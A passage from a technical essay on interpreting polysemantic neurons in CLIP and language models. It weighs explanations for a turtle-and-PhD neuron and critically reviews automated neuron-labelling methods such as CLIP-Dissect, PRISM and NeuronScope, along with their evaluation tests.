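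The mixture of subjects a neuron responds to seems to change with how strongly it activates. In some neurons each subject has its own range of activations, but in many others the ranges overlap.

### Three readings of a weak activation

Suppose a picture without a turtle weakly activates a turtle neuron. The picture may be somewhat related to turtles, in which case the activation measures how relevant it is. It may contain weak evidence of a turtle, such as a patch of green shell behind a rock. Or the activation may be interference from an unrelated feature that shares the neuron.

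The Trump neuron's weaker response to Mike Pence looks like graded relevance, meaning that the neuron responds more strongly to pictures more closely related to Trump. The photographs in the comparison showed clear faces, so the weaker response probably isn't due to CLIP failing to recognize Pence. Goh and colleagues were struck by how well the neuron's response matched their own sense of how closely people are associated with Trump. A stricter test would be to have people who had not seen the activations rate how closely each picture relates to Trump. If graded relevance is right, their ratings should follow the activations even among images that activate the neuron weakly, and a sharper photograph of Pence should produce about the same response.

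The East Africa neuron fits the weak-evidence reading better. Suppose one picture in 100 comes from East Africa, a certain flag is 1,000 times as common in those pictures as in others, and a certain kind of face is ten times as common. A picture with the flag then has a 91% chance of coming from East Africa, and a picture with the face has a 9% chance. A neuron that tracked this probability would respond strongly to the flag and weakly to the face. It should also respond moderately to a blurred flag, and more strongly to two weak clues than to one.

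If the neuron responds to evidence that a picture is from East Africa, clues that point elsewhere should lower its response. Its value before the ReLU is negative for British flags, which is consistent with this. A better test would add a Chicago street sign to a portrait that activates the neuron moderately. The response should then drop, because the picture as a whole is now poor evidence of the region, whereas graded relevance predicts little change, because the face is as closely related to East Africa as before.

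Interference would cause weak activations with no sensible connection to the main subject. If a feature for ladders overlaps slightly with the turtle feature, a picture full of ladders could weakly activate the turtle neuron. Researchers could check this by removing the ladder feature from the layer's activations and seeing whether the weak response disappears. They could also retrain the network from different random weights. A neuron or latent for the same subject should have similar strong examples in both networks, but interference would give it different weak ones.

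Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model that differed from the first only in its random starting weights, and found a latent in it that also responded to Arabic script. The two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but the second latent was more precise at activations between 0 and 1. Some of the errors the first latent makes when it activates weakly are therefore probably accidents of training. The researchers also trained a new sparse autoencoder for the second model, so these accidents may come from the autoencoder rather than the language model.

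One neuron can have weak activations of all three kinds. Some of the dogs that activate the snow neuron may be huskies, which are associated with snow. Pictures of dogs on grass or sofas would show whether the response depends on that association. If those dogs activated the neuron just as much, dogs could be a second feature that the network uses or interference that later layers cancel out. The activations would look the same either way, so telling the two apart would require tracing the neuron's effect on the output.

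## What the neuron does to the model's output

CLIP matches pictures with captions, and a neuron affects the result only through later steps that use its activation. One could therefore argue that what the turtle-and-PhD neuron represents depends on how the rest of the network uses it. On this view, the model has a combined category, however odd it seems to people, if later steps treat turtles and PhDs alike, but not if they use other neurons to separate the two.

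The second half of this argument skips a step. Goh and colleagues examined a simple classifier that used an average of three CLIP neurons per category, and found that a dog neuron counted as evidence for Siberian huskies, miniature pinschers and border collies. CLIP needs other neurons to tell these breeds apart, but "dog" is still a concept. A network can separate two things and still benefit from grouping them, for example when a caption says only "dog". So for the turtle neuron, we need to ask whether CLIP benefits from grouping turtles with PhDs.

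### Why switching a neuron off reveals little

Switching the neuron off to see what changes works badly, and *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* explains why. It studies a version of CLIP that processes images with a transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and keeps a running list of numbers for each patch. One extra list, the class token, becomes the output. A neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to these running lists. Components called attention heads then take weighted averages over the patches and add them to the class token.

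A neuron's direct effect is what it adds directly to the class token. In CLIP this is nearly the same for every picture, so it reveals little about what the neuron does. The indirect effect is the total change in the output when researchers replace the neuron's activation with its average. This is also hard to interpret, because many neurons encode the same concept and the others compensate when one is altered (self-repair).

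The second-order effect lies between the two. It measures what the neuron contributes through later attention heads that pass the result straight to the output:

φ(I) = Σ [pᵢ(I) · aᵢʰ(I)] · [P Wʰ w]

The sum covers every patch i and every later attention head h. For picture I, pᵢ is the neuron's activation at patch i, and aᵢʰ is the weight that head h gives to that patch. The second bracket is the same for every picture. It is the neuron's fixed list w multiplied by the head's matrix Wʰ and then by the projection P, which converts the result into the space where CLIP compares pictures with captions.

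The researchers compared the two measures on ImageNet, a standard test in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. CLIP still classified 52.3% of the photographs correctly when they replaced the indirect effects of all the neurons in one layer with averages, but 29.6% when they did the same with the second-order effects. The lower accuracy shows how much of the output came through these neurons. It does not show how well CLIP could work without them, because later layers could not adjust to the change.

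Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for less than 2% of the images. On the other images, replacing the effect with its average barely changed accuracy, but replacing it on only the 100 images with the largest effects reduced accuracy significantly. Oikarinen and Weng attributed far less of a neuron's effect to the strongest images, but they studied a different network and also counted changes too small to affect the classification.

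### Putting the effect into words

A neuron's second-order effects on different images lie roughly along one direction. In the layer above, the best single direction accounted for 48.2% of the variation, compared with 11.0% for indirect effects. Using only this direction for each neuron barely changed accuracy, even though it leaves out more than half of the variation.

Captions have directions in the same space, so the researchers could describe a neuron's direction r as a weighted sum of a few texts:

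r ≈ γ₁t₁ + γ₂t₂ + … + γₘtₘ

Each t is the direction of a text, and each γ is that text's weight, which is negative if the neuron pushes the output away from the text. An algorithm chose the texts from either the 30,000 most common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy was close to the original model's.

The researchers use ships and cars as their example of unrelated concepts that share a neuron. The top words for one such neuron were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it had the largest effect showed cars and boats. But ships and cars are both vehicles, and the neuron's top image descriptions suggest an even closer link. They mention a stretch limousine, a pinstripe suit, a celebrity endorsing a brand, and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. Apart from the dog, these could all belong to a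 topic such as luxury. "Cirrus" is a type of cloud, but it is also the name of a company that makes private planes. A fair test would be to check whether pictures of mansions and champagne also have a large effect through the neuron.

The images are better evidence that the neuron has many meanings than the length of the lists is. More kinds of subject appeared when the researchers looked at the top 50 images instead of the top ten. The length of the lists is not evidence of many meanings, because enough texts can approximate any direction.

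The paper also shows that shared neurons can cause mistakes. The researchers generated pictures of one kind of thing that also contained objects linked to another kind through shared neurons. When CLIP had to choose between the two kinds, it chose wrongly for an average of 22.7% of the pictures in a test with dogs and deer, and for between 5.3% and 8.0% in four other tests. When the researchers chose the neurons at random, the averages were between 0% and 1.3%. CLIP still classified most of the pictures correctly. Each test also drew on 100 neurons, so any one of them probably had a small effect.

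### Splitting the effect by attention head

The turtle neuron would be in a CLIP model with a different design, called a ResNet, to which the method above does not directly apply. Bu and Gandelsman (2025) adapted the method to the last layer of such a model in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*. That layer's neurons feed the final pooling step, which has 48 attention heads. Bu and Gandelsman calculated each neuron's contribution through each head separately.

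For any one neuron and head, the contribution is a fixed list of numbers multiplied by a single number that depends on the picture, so it always lies along one direction. As the formula implies, describing every neuron-head pair by a single direction left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 70.7%. Describing each whole neuron by a single direction reduced accuracy to 66.9%, and using four directions per neuron still gave 70.0%, slightly below the original.

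A neuron in this type of CLIP can affect the output differently on two pictures, even when it is equally active on both. Suppose the turtle neuron is active on a turtle's shell and on a graduation cap. If one head gives more weight to the shell and another to the cap, the neuron will push the output in different directions on the two pictures, so equal activations would not prove that CLIP treats the subjects alike.

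One neuron in the study responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one attention head is largest for pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. Bu and Gandelsman call this a sub-concept. But the direction of the contribution is much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing", and its description contains no word for clothing. The head seems to affect which images make the neuron move the output towards "butterfly" more than it affects the direction of that movement.

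There is limited evidence that such sub-concepts are common. Bu and Gandelsman chose six neurons at random, asked ChatGPT to look for sub-concepts in the top images, and inspected about five of the 48 heads for each neuron. They found several sub-concepts for every neuron, but they do not report how many ChatGPT finds in random groups of the same neuron's images. Some neuron-head pairs still responded to unrelated things, so splitting the turtle neuron by head might not separate its subjects.

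### Secondary roles and the finance neuron

A neuron can contribute to captions about something other than its main subject. Goh and colleagues studied this with captions of the form "I feel X". They approximated CLIP's score for a picture and a caption as

score ≈ xᵀWy / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where x lists the activations of the vision neurons, y represents the caption, and W is a fixed matrix. For a given caption, Wy supplies one weight per neuron, which shows how much that neuron counts towards the caption.

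CLIP has fewer emotion neurons than English has words for emotions, and it represents many of these words by combining neurons. "Jealous" is roughly a success neuron plus a grumpy neuron, and "bored" is a relaxed neuron plus a grumpy neuron. A neuron that responds mainly to jail and incarceration helps represent "persecuted", one that responds most strongly to question marks helps represent "curious", and one for the years 2000 to 2012 helps represent "embarrassed".

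These results come from an approximation, and the researchers removed some neurons from the combinations by hand. As a check, they raised the activation of the top neuron in each combination they showed, using a blank image. This increased the score for the emotion word, but they do not say by how much.

A label for the jail neuron based on the images that activate it most strongly would miss its role in "persecuted". The turtle neuron could likewise help with captions that mention neither turtles nor PhDs. But a neuron's uses may not reveal a single meaning either, because they can be as varied as the images that activate it. The grumpy neuron, for example, contributes to both "jealous" and "bored", and only the other active neurons determine which one CLIP recognises.

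CLIP's finance neuron responds to piggy banks, the string "$$$", and the words "price" and "cheap". OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of research by Goh and colleagues, reports that forcing this neuron to fire can make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. When Goh and colleagues added dollar signs to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, CLIP classified 36.4% of them as piggy banks.

The mistake makes sense if the neuron represents money. Few ImageNet categories are closely connected with money, so "piggy bank" may be the nearest available answer. A category containing both dollar signs and piggy banks would then be real for this task, even if CLIP could tell the two apart in another. The test does not isolate the neuron, because the added text also activates other neurons. A stronger test would be to keep the dollar signs in the picture, hold the finance neuron at its usual level, and see whether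 the mistake disappears.

### When inputs and outputs suggest different labels

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compares labels based on a unit's inputs with labels based on its effects, where a unit is a neuron or sparse autoencoder latent in a language model. One way to label a unit by its effects is to read its output directly as scores for words in the model's vocabulary. Another is to raise the unit's activation and record which words become more likely.

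One unit activates on text about business and financial competition, and it makes the model more likely to produce words about war. The idea of conflict connects the two topics, as in trade wars and bidding wars, but somebody who saw only the inputs would have missed it.

The researchers compared both kinds of label for 100 latents and sorted the pairs by hand:

| How the labels compare | Share of latents |
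|---|---|
| They are similar | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output label is a broader version of the input label | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

The sample included only labels that had passed tests of how well they described the unit, so the figures may not apply to units that are hard to label. Output labels are also imperfect. In one test, another language model tried to pick which of three sets of generated texts matched a label. For units in the layers that contain neurons, it was right about 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

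A mismatch between a unit's input and output does not always mean that the unit has two subjects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a latent that activates strongly on the word "primary". When the researchers raised its activation far enough, the model repeated the word "school". Language models predict the next word, and "school" often follows "primary", so detecting "primary" and promoting "school" are parts of the same prediction. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) also finds neurons that write to directions they do not detect in their input.

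CLIP's vision side does not predict a next word, so this explanation would not apply to the turtle neuron. If the neuron responded to images of turtles and PhDs but mainly raised the scores of captions about patience, that would be good evidence of a shared meaning. If it raised only the scores of captions about turtles and captions about PhDs, its effect on the output would not explain why it responds to both.

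### Unnaturally large changes

Changing an activation shows what a network does in the altered state, which may be one that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention often produce such states. Some are harmless, but others can mislead researchers about how the network normally works. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which an intervention succeeded through a normally dormant pathway. It also cites evidence that interaction effects grow as the new activations move further from the original ones.

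In CLIP, a large enough change can make almost any picture match a neuron's favourite captions. CLIP compares pictures and captions by the direction of their lists, ignoring length. Suppose a picture's list has length 1 and is perpendicular to the neuron's direction. If an intervention adds a push of size a in that direction, the cosine similarity between the picture and the neuron's direction becomes

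a / √(1 + a²).

This is about 0.10 for a push of 0.1, 0.71 for a push of 1, and 0.995 for a push of 10. The largest push leaves almost nothing of the original picture. If a picture of a ladder matched "PhD" under these conditions, we would learn which way the neuron pushes, but little about what it does on real pictures.

Keeping the neuron's activation within its usual range helps but does not remove the problem. If researchers switched off the turtle neuron while every other neuron that responds to turtles stayed active, that combination of activations might still never occur naturally.

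### An experiment on the turtle-and-PhD neuron

Researchers would first have to find the neuron. OpenAI released the weights of two CLIP models with the neuron research, so researchers could start by listing the neurons in those models that respond to turtles and PhDs in both photographs and writing. They would then collect turtle pictures that activate the neuron and calculate how much it and the other neurons contribute to each caption's score. The last layer is convenient for this because, for a given set of attention weights, the contributions add up before CLIP normalizes the length of the image embedding, and no later neurons can compensate for a change.

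Suppose the contributions on turtle pictures looked like this, in invented units:

| Source of the contribution | "Turtle" caption | "PhD" caption | "Ladder" caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The turtle-and-PhD neuron | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other neurons, if two features share the neuron | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Other neurons, if turtles and PhDs belong together | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If two separate features share the neuron, its push towards "PhD" is an error on turtle pictures, and other neurons should cancel it, leaving the total for "PhD" at 0, the same as for "ladder". Lowering the neuron's activation to its level on ordinary pictures would remove its push, and the total for "PhD" would fall to −2, below "ladder", because the other neurons would still be subtracting 2. If turtles and PhDs belong together in CLIP, the total for "PhD" starts at 2, and the same change would lower it only to 0.

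Other neurons might make "PhD" a less likely output for any picture of an animal, so the researchers would need to compare turtle pictures with pictures of animals that don't activate the neuron, such as frogs. Only a stronger correction on the turtle pictures would support the view that two features share the neuron. Finding no correction would be weaker evidence against that view, because turtles and PhDs are rarely both plausible labels for the same picture, and the error may have affected the training loss too little for training to remove it.

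The neuron might also push turtle pictures only towards "turtle" and PhD pictures only towards "PhD", because different attention heads carry its output. The pooling step would then already separate the subjects, which would favour two features even if other neurons made no correction.

The topic view and the nameless-concept view both predict no special correction, but they predict different effects on other captions. If the neuron tracks a topic, it should also raise the scores of captions about things that often appear with turtles or PhDs, and most of all captions about whatever links the two. If it represents a nameless concept, it should raise the scores of captions that fit a rule written down in advance, including captions about things that rarely appear with either subject. For example, if the rule were slow progress, the neuron should raise the score of "still under construction"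 on a picture of roadworks, and lowering its activation should make CLIP worse at matching that picture with its real caption.

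## How neurons are labelled and how the labels are tested

The label "turtle+PhD" could be based on a glance at a few images that strongly activate the neuron, or on sorting hundreds of images. If it describes only the images that activate the neuron most strongly, the neuron may also respond to other things that nobody has noticed, and the three views would be rival explanations of an incomplete description.

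### Labels from people and from word lists

Goh and colleagues sorted images by hand to study a few of CLIP's neurons. Sorting 400 images for each of the 2,560 neurons in the same layer would take about a million judgements, so researchers have long tried to automate the work.

An early method, Network Dissection (2017), uses images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each object or other concept. Researchers find the places where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% and compare them with the pixels for each concept. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, describe the score as intersection over union:

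IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

The counts run over all the images. A neuron counts as a detector of a concept if the score is above 0.04.

That threshold is low. Suppose a neuron's active region covers 1,000 pixels, 600 of them on turtles and 400 on PhDs, and that turtles fill 1,400 pixels in the whole collection. The score for "turtle" is 600 / (1,000 + 1,400 − 600), or 0.33. The neuron easily passes as a turtle detector, and if the collection has no category for PhDs, the test can't identify what the other 400 pixels have in common.

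A later version replaces the hand-marked pixels with a second network that finds the objects. According to Bau Lab, researchers used this version on a network that classifies scenes, then checked some labels by switching neurons off. When they switched off a neuron labelled "snow", the network's accuracy at recognising ski resorts fell by 9–10%. In 2020, Mu and Andreas also extended the method to allow logical combinations of concepts as labels, such as "turtle or PhD".

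CLIP-Dissect labels neurons without needing images with marked pixels. It uses CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words matches each image in a large collection. It also records a neuron's average activation on each image, then chooses the word whose scores best match those activations. CLIP-Dissect labelled all the neurons in five layers of ResNet50 in four minutes, and its labels were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. It labelled one neuron "graduating", so it is at least plausible that an image network has a neuron for people in academic gowns.

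For a neuron with two subjects, the label can depend on how one defines the best match. One of the measures that Oikarinen and Weng tried multiplies together a word's probabilities for all of the neuron's top images, with a correction for words that fit many images anyway. Suppose the top ten images show six turtles and four PhDs. CLIP gives "turtle" a probability of 0.9 on each turtle and 0.001 on each PhD, and gives "slow" a probability of 0.1 on all ten. If the correction is the same for both words, the comparison is between

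- "turtle": 0.9⁶ × 0.001⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹³
- "slow": 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰

"Slow" scores almost 200 times higher than "turtle". Oikarinen and Weng prefer a measure that treats each image's membership in the top group as uncertain. If the probability of membership is 0.9 for all ten images, each factor p becomes 1 + 0.9(p − 1), so images that do not fit a label lower its score less. "Turtle" then scores almost 1,000 times higher than "slow". The first formula suggests that the neuron responds to a hidden unifying concept and the second that it responds to a single ordinary subject, although the images are the same and neither label mentions PhDs.

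Using CLIP to label its own neurons has another problem. If CLIP confuses turtles with PhDs, its scores for those words may contain the same confusion.

### Labels from language models

In 2023, Bills and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. GPT-4 read text excerpts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a label describing what activated the neuron. It then used only the label to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Many later methods follow the same pattern.

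The choice of examples matters both when labelling a neuron and when testing the label. Suppose 60% of the images that activate a neuron show turtles and 40% show PhDs, but the 20 strongest activations all come from turtles. Anyone who looks only at those 20 will write "turtles". Twenty activating images chosen at random would almost certainly lead to a different label, because the probability that they all show turtles is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000.

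A test of a label can repeat the mistake made in labelling. Bills and colleagues scored each label on ten excerpts, the five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. If the same test used images, and one image in 1,000 showed a PhD, the five random images would include a PhD only 0.5% of the time. The label "turtles" would look perfect in the other 99.5% of tests, even though it misses 40% of the images that activate the neuron.

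Suppose also that every turtle and every PhD activates the neuron and nothing else does. Three possible labels would perform as follows:

| Label | Fits the 20 strongest images | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turtles" | 20 | 60% | 100% |
| "Turtles or PhDs" | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| "Animals or people" | 20 | 100% | Very low |

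The strongest images do not distinguish between the labels. Together, the other two columns leave only "turtles or PhDs", which is correct in that it predicts every activation. But the label would be just as correct if two features shared the neuron, if the neuron tracked a topic, or if it represented a concept with no name whose only examples in the collection were turtles and PhDs. A label with a perfect score therefore describes when the neuron activates, but may not describe one concept.

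### Confident labels that were wrong

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) measured both kinds of error in GPT-4's labels. It sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 most confident labels, those with a score of at least 0.8.

For each label, another language model, GPT-3.5, listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and wrote a sentence containing each. The researchers checked whether these sentences activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those strings fitted the label. They inspected the test sentences by hand, found that more than 95% were valid, and removed the rest.

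On average, a neuron activated for 64% of the strings that fitted its label, and 50% of the strings that activated it fitted the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" activated for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and one labelled "color-related words" did not activate for "magenta". Huang and colleagues call the 64% figure precision and the 50% figure recall because they treat the label as the prediction. The terms would be swapped if the neuron's activation were treated as the prediction.

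The labels were still informative. Combining the two percentages into one score from 0 to 1 gives 0.56 for GPT-4's labels and 0.00 for labels paired with random neurons. But GPT-4's own scores did not help identify the better labels among these 300, since their correlation with the combined score was −0.1. The sample covered only a narrow range of GPT-4 scores, which tends to weaken any correlation, so this result does not show that GPT-4's scores are useless across all 300,000 neurons.

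Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can score well with the example of a neuron that activates only for "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong. The original test reveals this only if one of its five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share n of excerpts contain it, the probability is

1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

for small n. With n at one in 10,000, that is about 0.05%. This label is too broad, whereas "turtles" is too narrow in the example above, but the test misses both errors because five random examples seldom include anything rare.

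The researchers also tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. They ran the model on one sentence with some activations copied from another. For instance, GPT-2 XL might process "The year after 2023 is" with some neurons set to the values they have for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer "2001".

On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though they had somewhat more effect on tasks involving numbers. Neurons chosen by correlating their activations with the relevant words had far more effect. In the first layer, the 20% with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is still hundreds of neurons. Changing a single neuron did not change the answer in the expected way on any task tested.

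The failure of single neurons is weak evidence against their labels, because other neurons often carry the same information. The comparison with random neurons is stronger evidence, since both groups had the same number of neurons and redundancy affected them equally.

Some labels are also too vague to be shown wrong. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues ask whether this covers pizza ingredients, all Italian food, or both. A label like "turtles and related things" would have the same problem, because a reader could find some way to relate a PhD to a turtle. Huang and colleagues suggest that labels might be better written in a formal language, such as a programming language. The labeller would then have to commit to a rule, though a rule for what a turtle looks like would be hard to write.

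### When the label depends on the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that a single neuron in the language model BERT can appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. The pattern that seems to activate a neuron can differ between datasets, so a label that matches every example in one dataset can still be wrong about another.

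The researchers attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. The same problem would arise with pictures. If one team studied the turtle-and-PhD neuron with wildlife photographs and another with photographs from university websites, the first would probably call it a turtle neuron and the second a PhD neuron. Each label would also pass a test on new pictures from the same source, so the teams would discover the disagreement only by exchanging pictures.

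Combinations of BERT's neurons can produce the same illusion, possibly because the sentences furthest along any direction tend to lie close together, and sentences that lie close together tend to be alike. Whatever the reason, a coherent set of top examples does not show that a neuron is a special unit of meaning. A useful control for the turtle neuron would be to label the top images for random combinations of neurons in the same layer, using the same method, and see how often they produce equally strange pairs.

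*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may not affect the neurons it studies, which each promote one particular next word and probably behave more consistently than neurons in general. Each set of examples also came from at least two of the datasets that make up The Pile, a varied collection of text. The paper accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. The 60/40 neuron has this problem, because the 20 images that activate it most strongly would all show turtles, even in a mixed collection of wildlife and university photographs.

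### PRISM: five labels per neuron

One response is to stop asking for a single label. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, group a neuron's examples before labelling them:

1. They run a large collection of web text through the model and take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of the neuron's activations.
2. A second model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a standard algorithm sorts the excerpts into five clusters.
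3. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in each cluster, with the activating words highlighted, and describes what they share.

The average similarity between the five descriptions then measures polysemanticity, with low similarity suggesting that the neuron responds to several subjects. Five versions of "time", for example, would suggest only one.

To test a description, Gemini writes ten new texts that fit it. The researchers compare the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 control texts. The result, called AUC, is the probability that a fitting text activates the neuron more than a control text does, so a useless label should score about 0.5. For 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the averages were:

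| Label | AUC |
|---|---|
| One label per neuron, from Bills and colleagues | 0.64 |
| PRISM, average of its five labels | 0.65 |
| PRISM, best of its five labels | 0.85 |
| Labels borrowed from other neurons, average | 0.52 |
| Labels borrowed from other neurons, best of five | 0.65 |
| PRISM with one cluster and so one label | 0.75 |

Kopf and colleagues base their claim of greater accuracy mainly on PRISM's score of 0.85, but they compare the best of five PRISM labels with a single label from the older method. Choosing the best of five raises the score by 0.20 for a neuron's own labels, and by 0.13 even for labels that belong to other neurons. The average PRISM label is no better than the older method's label. With only one cluster, PRISM does seem to do better than the older method, although the confidence intervals overlap. Any such improvement must come from the examples or the labelling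 model, because one cluster allows only one label.

The scores also depend on which model writes the test texts. When the researchers replaced Gemini with each of three other models, the best PRISM label still beat the older label, but its score fell to between 0.58 and 0.71. The average PRISM label scored slightly below the older one with all three models.

These numbers mostly don't show how much additional labels help, because the test doesn't measure whether a description is complete. Texts about turtles would activate the 60/40 neuron more than control texts would, so "turtles" would score close to 1 on its own. Adding "PhDs" would correct a large omission without raising the score. A better test would count the activations that at least one of the neuron's labels explains, and penalize labels so broad that they explain everything.

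A small human study gives some support to PRISM's separate measure of polysemanticity. Seven participants from outside the project wrote their own descriptions of the clusters for eight units and rated how similar those descriptions were. Their ratings broadly followed PRISM's. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's was 0.38, on a scale where 1 means very similar. Eight units is a small sample, but the work took each participant 140 minutes on average.

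Different descriptions of a neuron may not mean different concepts. OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly monosemantic, but Kopf and colleagues present it as responding to a highly diverse set of concepts. Its descriptions include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. All three score at least 0.98. But an indefinite article often expresses a quantity or a period, as in "a year", and people often use such phrases when describing their experiences. The neuron might be responding to something simple that appears in all three kinds of text.

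PRISM could probably find both subjects of the turtle neuron if it were adapted to images. Suppose the neuron activates on one image in 1,000. A sample of 1,000 images spread over the top 1% would then contain about 60 turtles and 40 PhDs, which would probably fall into different clusters and largely determine the labels of those clusters. The other 900 images would not activate the neuron, but they would fill the remaining clusters, whose labels could make even a neuron that responds only to turtles look polysemantic.

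Separate clusters for turtles and PhDs would also be weak evidence of how CLIP represents them. The clusters come from a different model's similarity measurements, and that model would presumably separate turtles from PhDs whether CLIP stored them as two features or as one concept that has no name.

### NeuronScope: splitting and revising the labels

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides the descriptions instead of the examples. GPT-4o first writes broad explanations of a neuron's strongest excerpts, which come from chatbot conversations and web pages. It then splits these explanations into single conditions of the form "This neuron activates when …". An algorithm groups similar conditions and keeps the most typical one from each group. GPT-4o revises each of these for up to five rounds, writing eight candidates per round. A separate language model uses each candidate to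 predict the neuron's activations, and the score is again the correlation with the real activations. The candidate with the highest score is kept.

The researchers studied 200 neurons in each of 12 layers, four from each of three language models. Revision improved the average score in every layer, by about 0.05 to 0.10. In one layer of Llama, for example, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508. Some of the gain could be luck, because the procedure chooses among up to 40 candidates using the same kind of score that the researchers report.

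The paper compares NeuronScope with and without revision. Both versions produce the same number of labels per neuron, so the improvement shows that revision helps, but it doesn't show that several labels are better than one. To compare NeuronScope with an earlier single-label method, the paper presents the descriptions of five neurons side by side, without scores.

NeuronScope found between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma and Qwen. These figures count groups of descriptions, which need not be separate subjects. One Llama neuron has three descriptions: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions, and any town in the world. The third includes the first two. The older method described the same neuron as responding to American cities, including Rolla, Corvallis and Auburn, in contexts such as universities. That label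 sounds like one subject and is arguably more informative.

Splitting can also drop a topic from the explanation. Liu and colleagues show each stage of the labelling process for another Llama neuron. The first of the three raw explanations is about calculation, with words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", and the other two are about program code. After splitting, grouping and revision, there are six labels, all about code. Two mention the "#" symbol and two concern faulty or unfinished code, but none mentions calculation. If calculation did activate the neuron, the six labels describe it less completely than the raw explanations did.

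Counting labels doesn't settle whether the turtle neuron represents a concept, because the count depends on how the labels are grouped. If NeuronScope returned "sea turtles", "tortoises", "people in graduation gowns" and "the letters PhD", a researcher could merge the four labels into two subjects, or into one if a rule covered them all, without learning anything new about CLIP.

### Finding the odd one out

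The odd-one-out test that Paulo and Belrose used on strong and weak activations does not use labels. They adapted it from Chang and colleagues' test of topic models, and count a latent as interpretable if people can recognise what activates it, even if those people cannot describe the pattern. The test is therefore better suited to concepts without names than any test of descriptions.

The four activating examples in each set come from the same tenth of the latent's activations, ranked by strength. The fifth, the intruder, is a text that activates other latents. It also has some highlighted words, so the highlighting does not reveal which example is the intruder.

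Suppose a researcher applied this to the 60/40 neuron, with a picture of a ladder as the intruder, and that the chosen tenth also contained 60% turtles and 40% PhDs. The four activating images would then fall into these patterns:

| Four activating images | Probability | What the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| All turtles or all PhDs | 0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴ = 15.5% | Four of a kind and a ladder |
| Two of each | 6 × 0.6² × 0.4² = 34.6% | Two pairs and a ladder |
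| Three of one and one of the other | 4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6 × 0.4³ = 49.9% | Three of a kind, a lone turtle or PhD, and a ladder |

About 84% of the sets contain both subjects. In 49.9% of all sets, there is a lone turtle or PhD that could be picked as the odd one out instead of the ladder. If the rater guesses between the two odd pictures in those sets and always finds the ladder in the rest, the accuracy is 50.1% + 49.9%/2, or about 75%.

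That is higher than the 65% that people averaged on the latents in Paulo and Belrose's study, so a neuron with two unrelated subjects could look more interpretable than a typical latent. A neuron with many unrelated subjects would score much lower, because nearly every picture would be an odd one out.

Drawing all four examples from one tenth of the range can hide a second subject. If turtles filled the top six tenths and PhDs the bottom four, no set would contain both, and the rater would score 100%. The variant in which the odd one out also activates the latent, but at a different level, would reveal the problem, because a PhD would stand out among four turtles, or the reverse.

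The study covered 56 latents from a small language model, and the researchers served as the human raters. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. For the most interpretable group, accuracy stayed above 75% even on the weakest activations. Two raters who judged the same 40 latents largely agreed (a correlation of 0.87), though each saw only three to five sets per latent.

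Language models can do most of the rating. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated with people's at about 0.84, while a small version of Llama got only 27% of its answers right, not much better than guessing. People generally found the latents more interpretable than Claude did. Paulo and Belrose see this as a sign that language models do not find convoluted patterns that people miss. One might expect Claude to do better than people on any latents that represent concepts only machines recognise, but Claude learned from human writing and is a different model from the one under study, so it may lack those concepts too.

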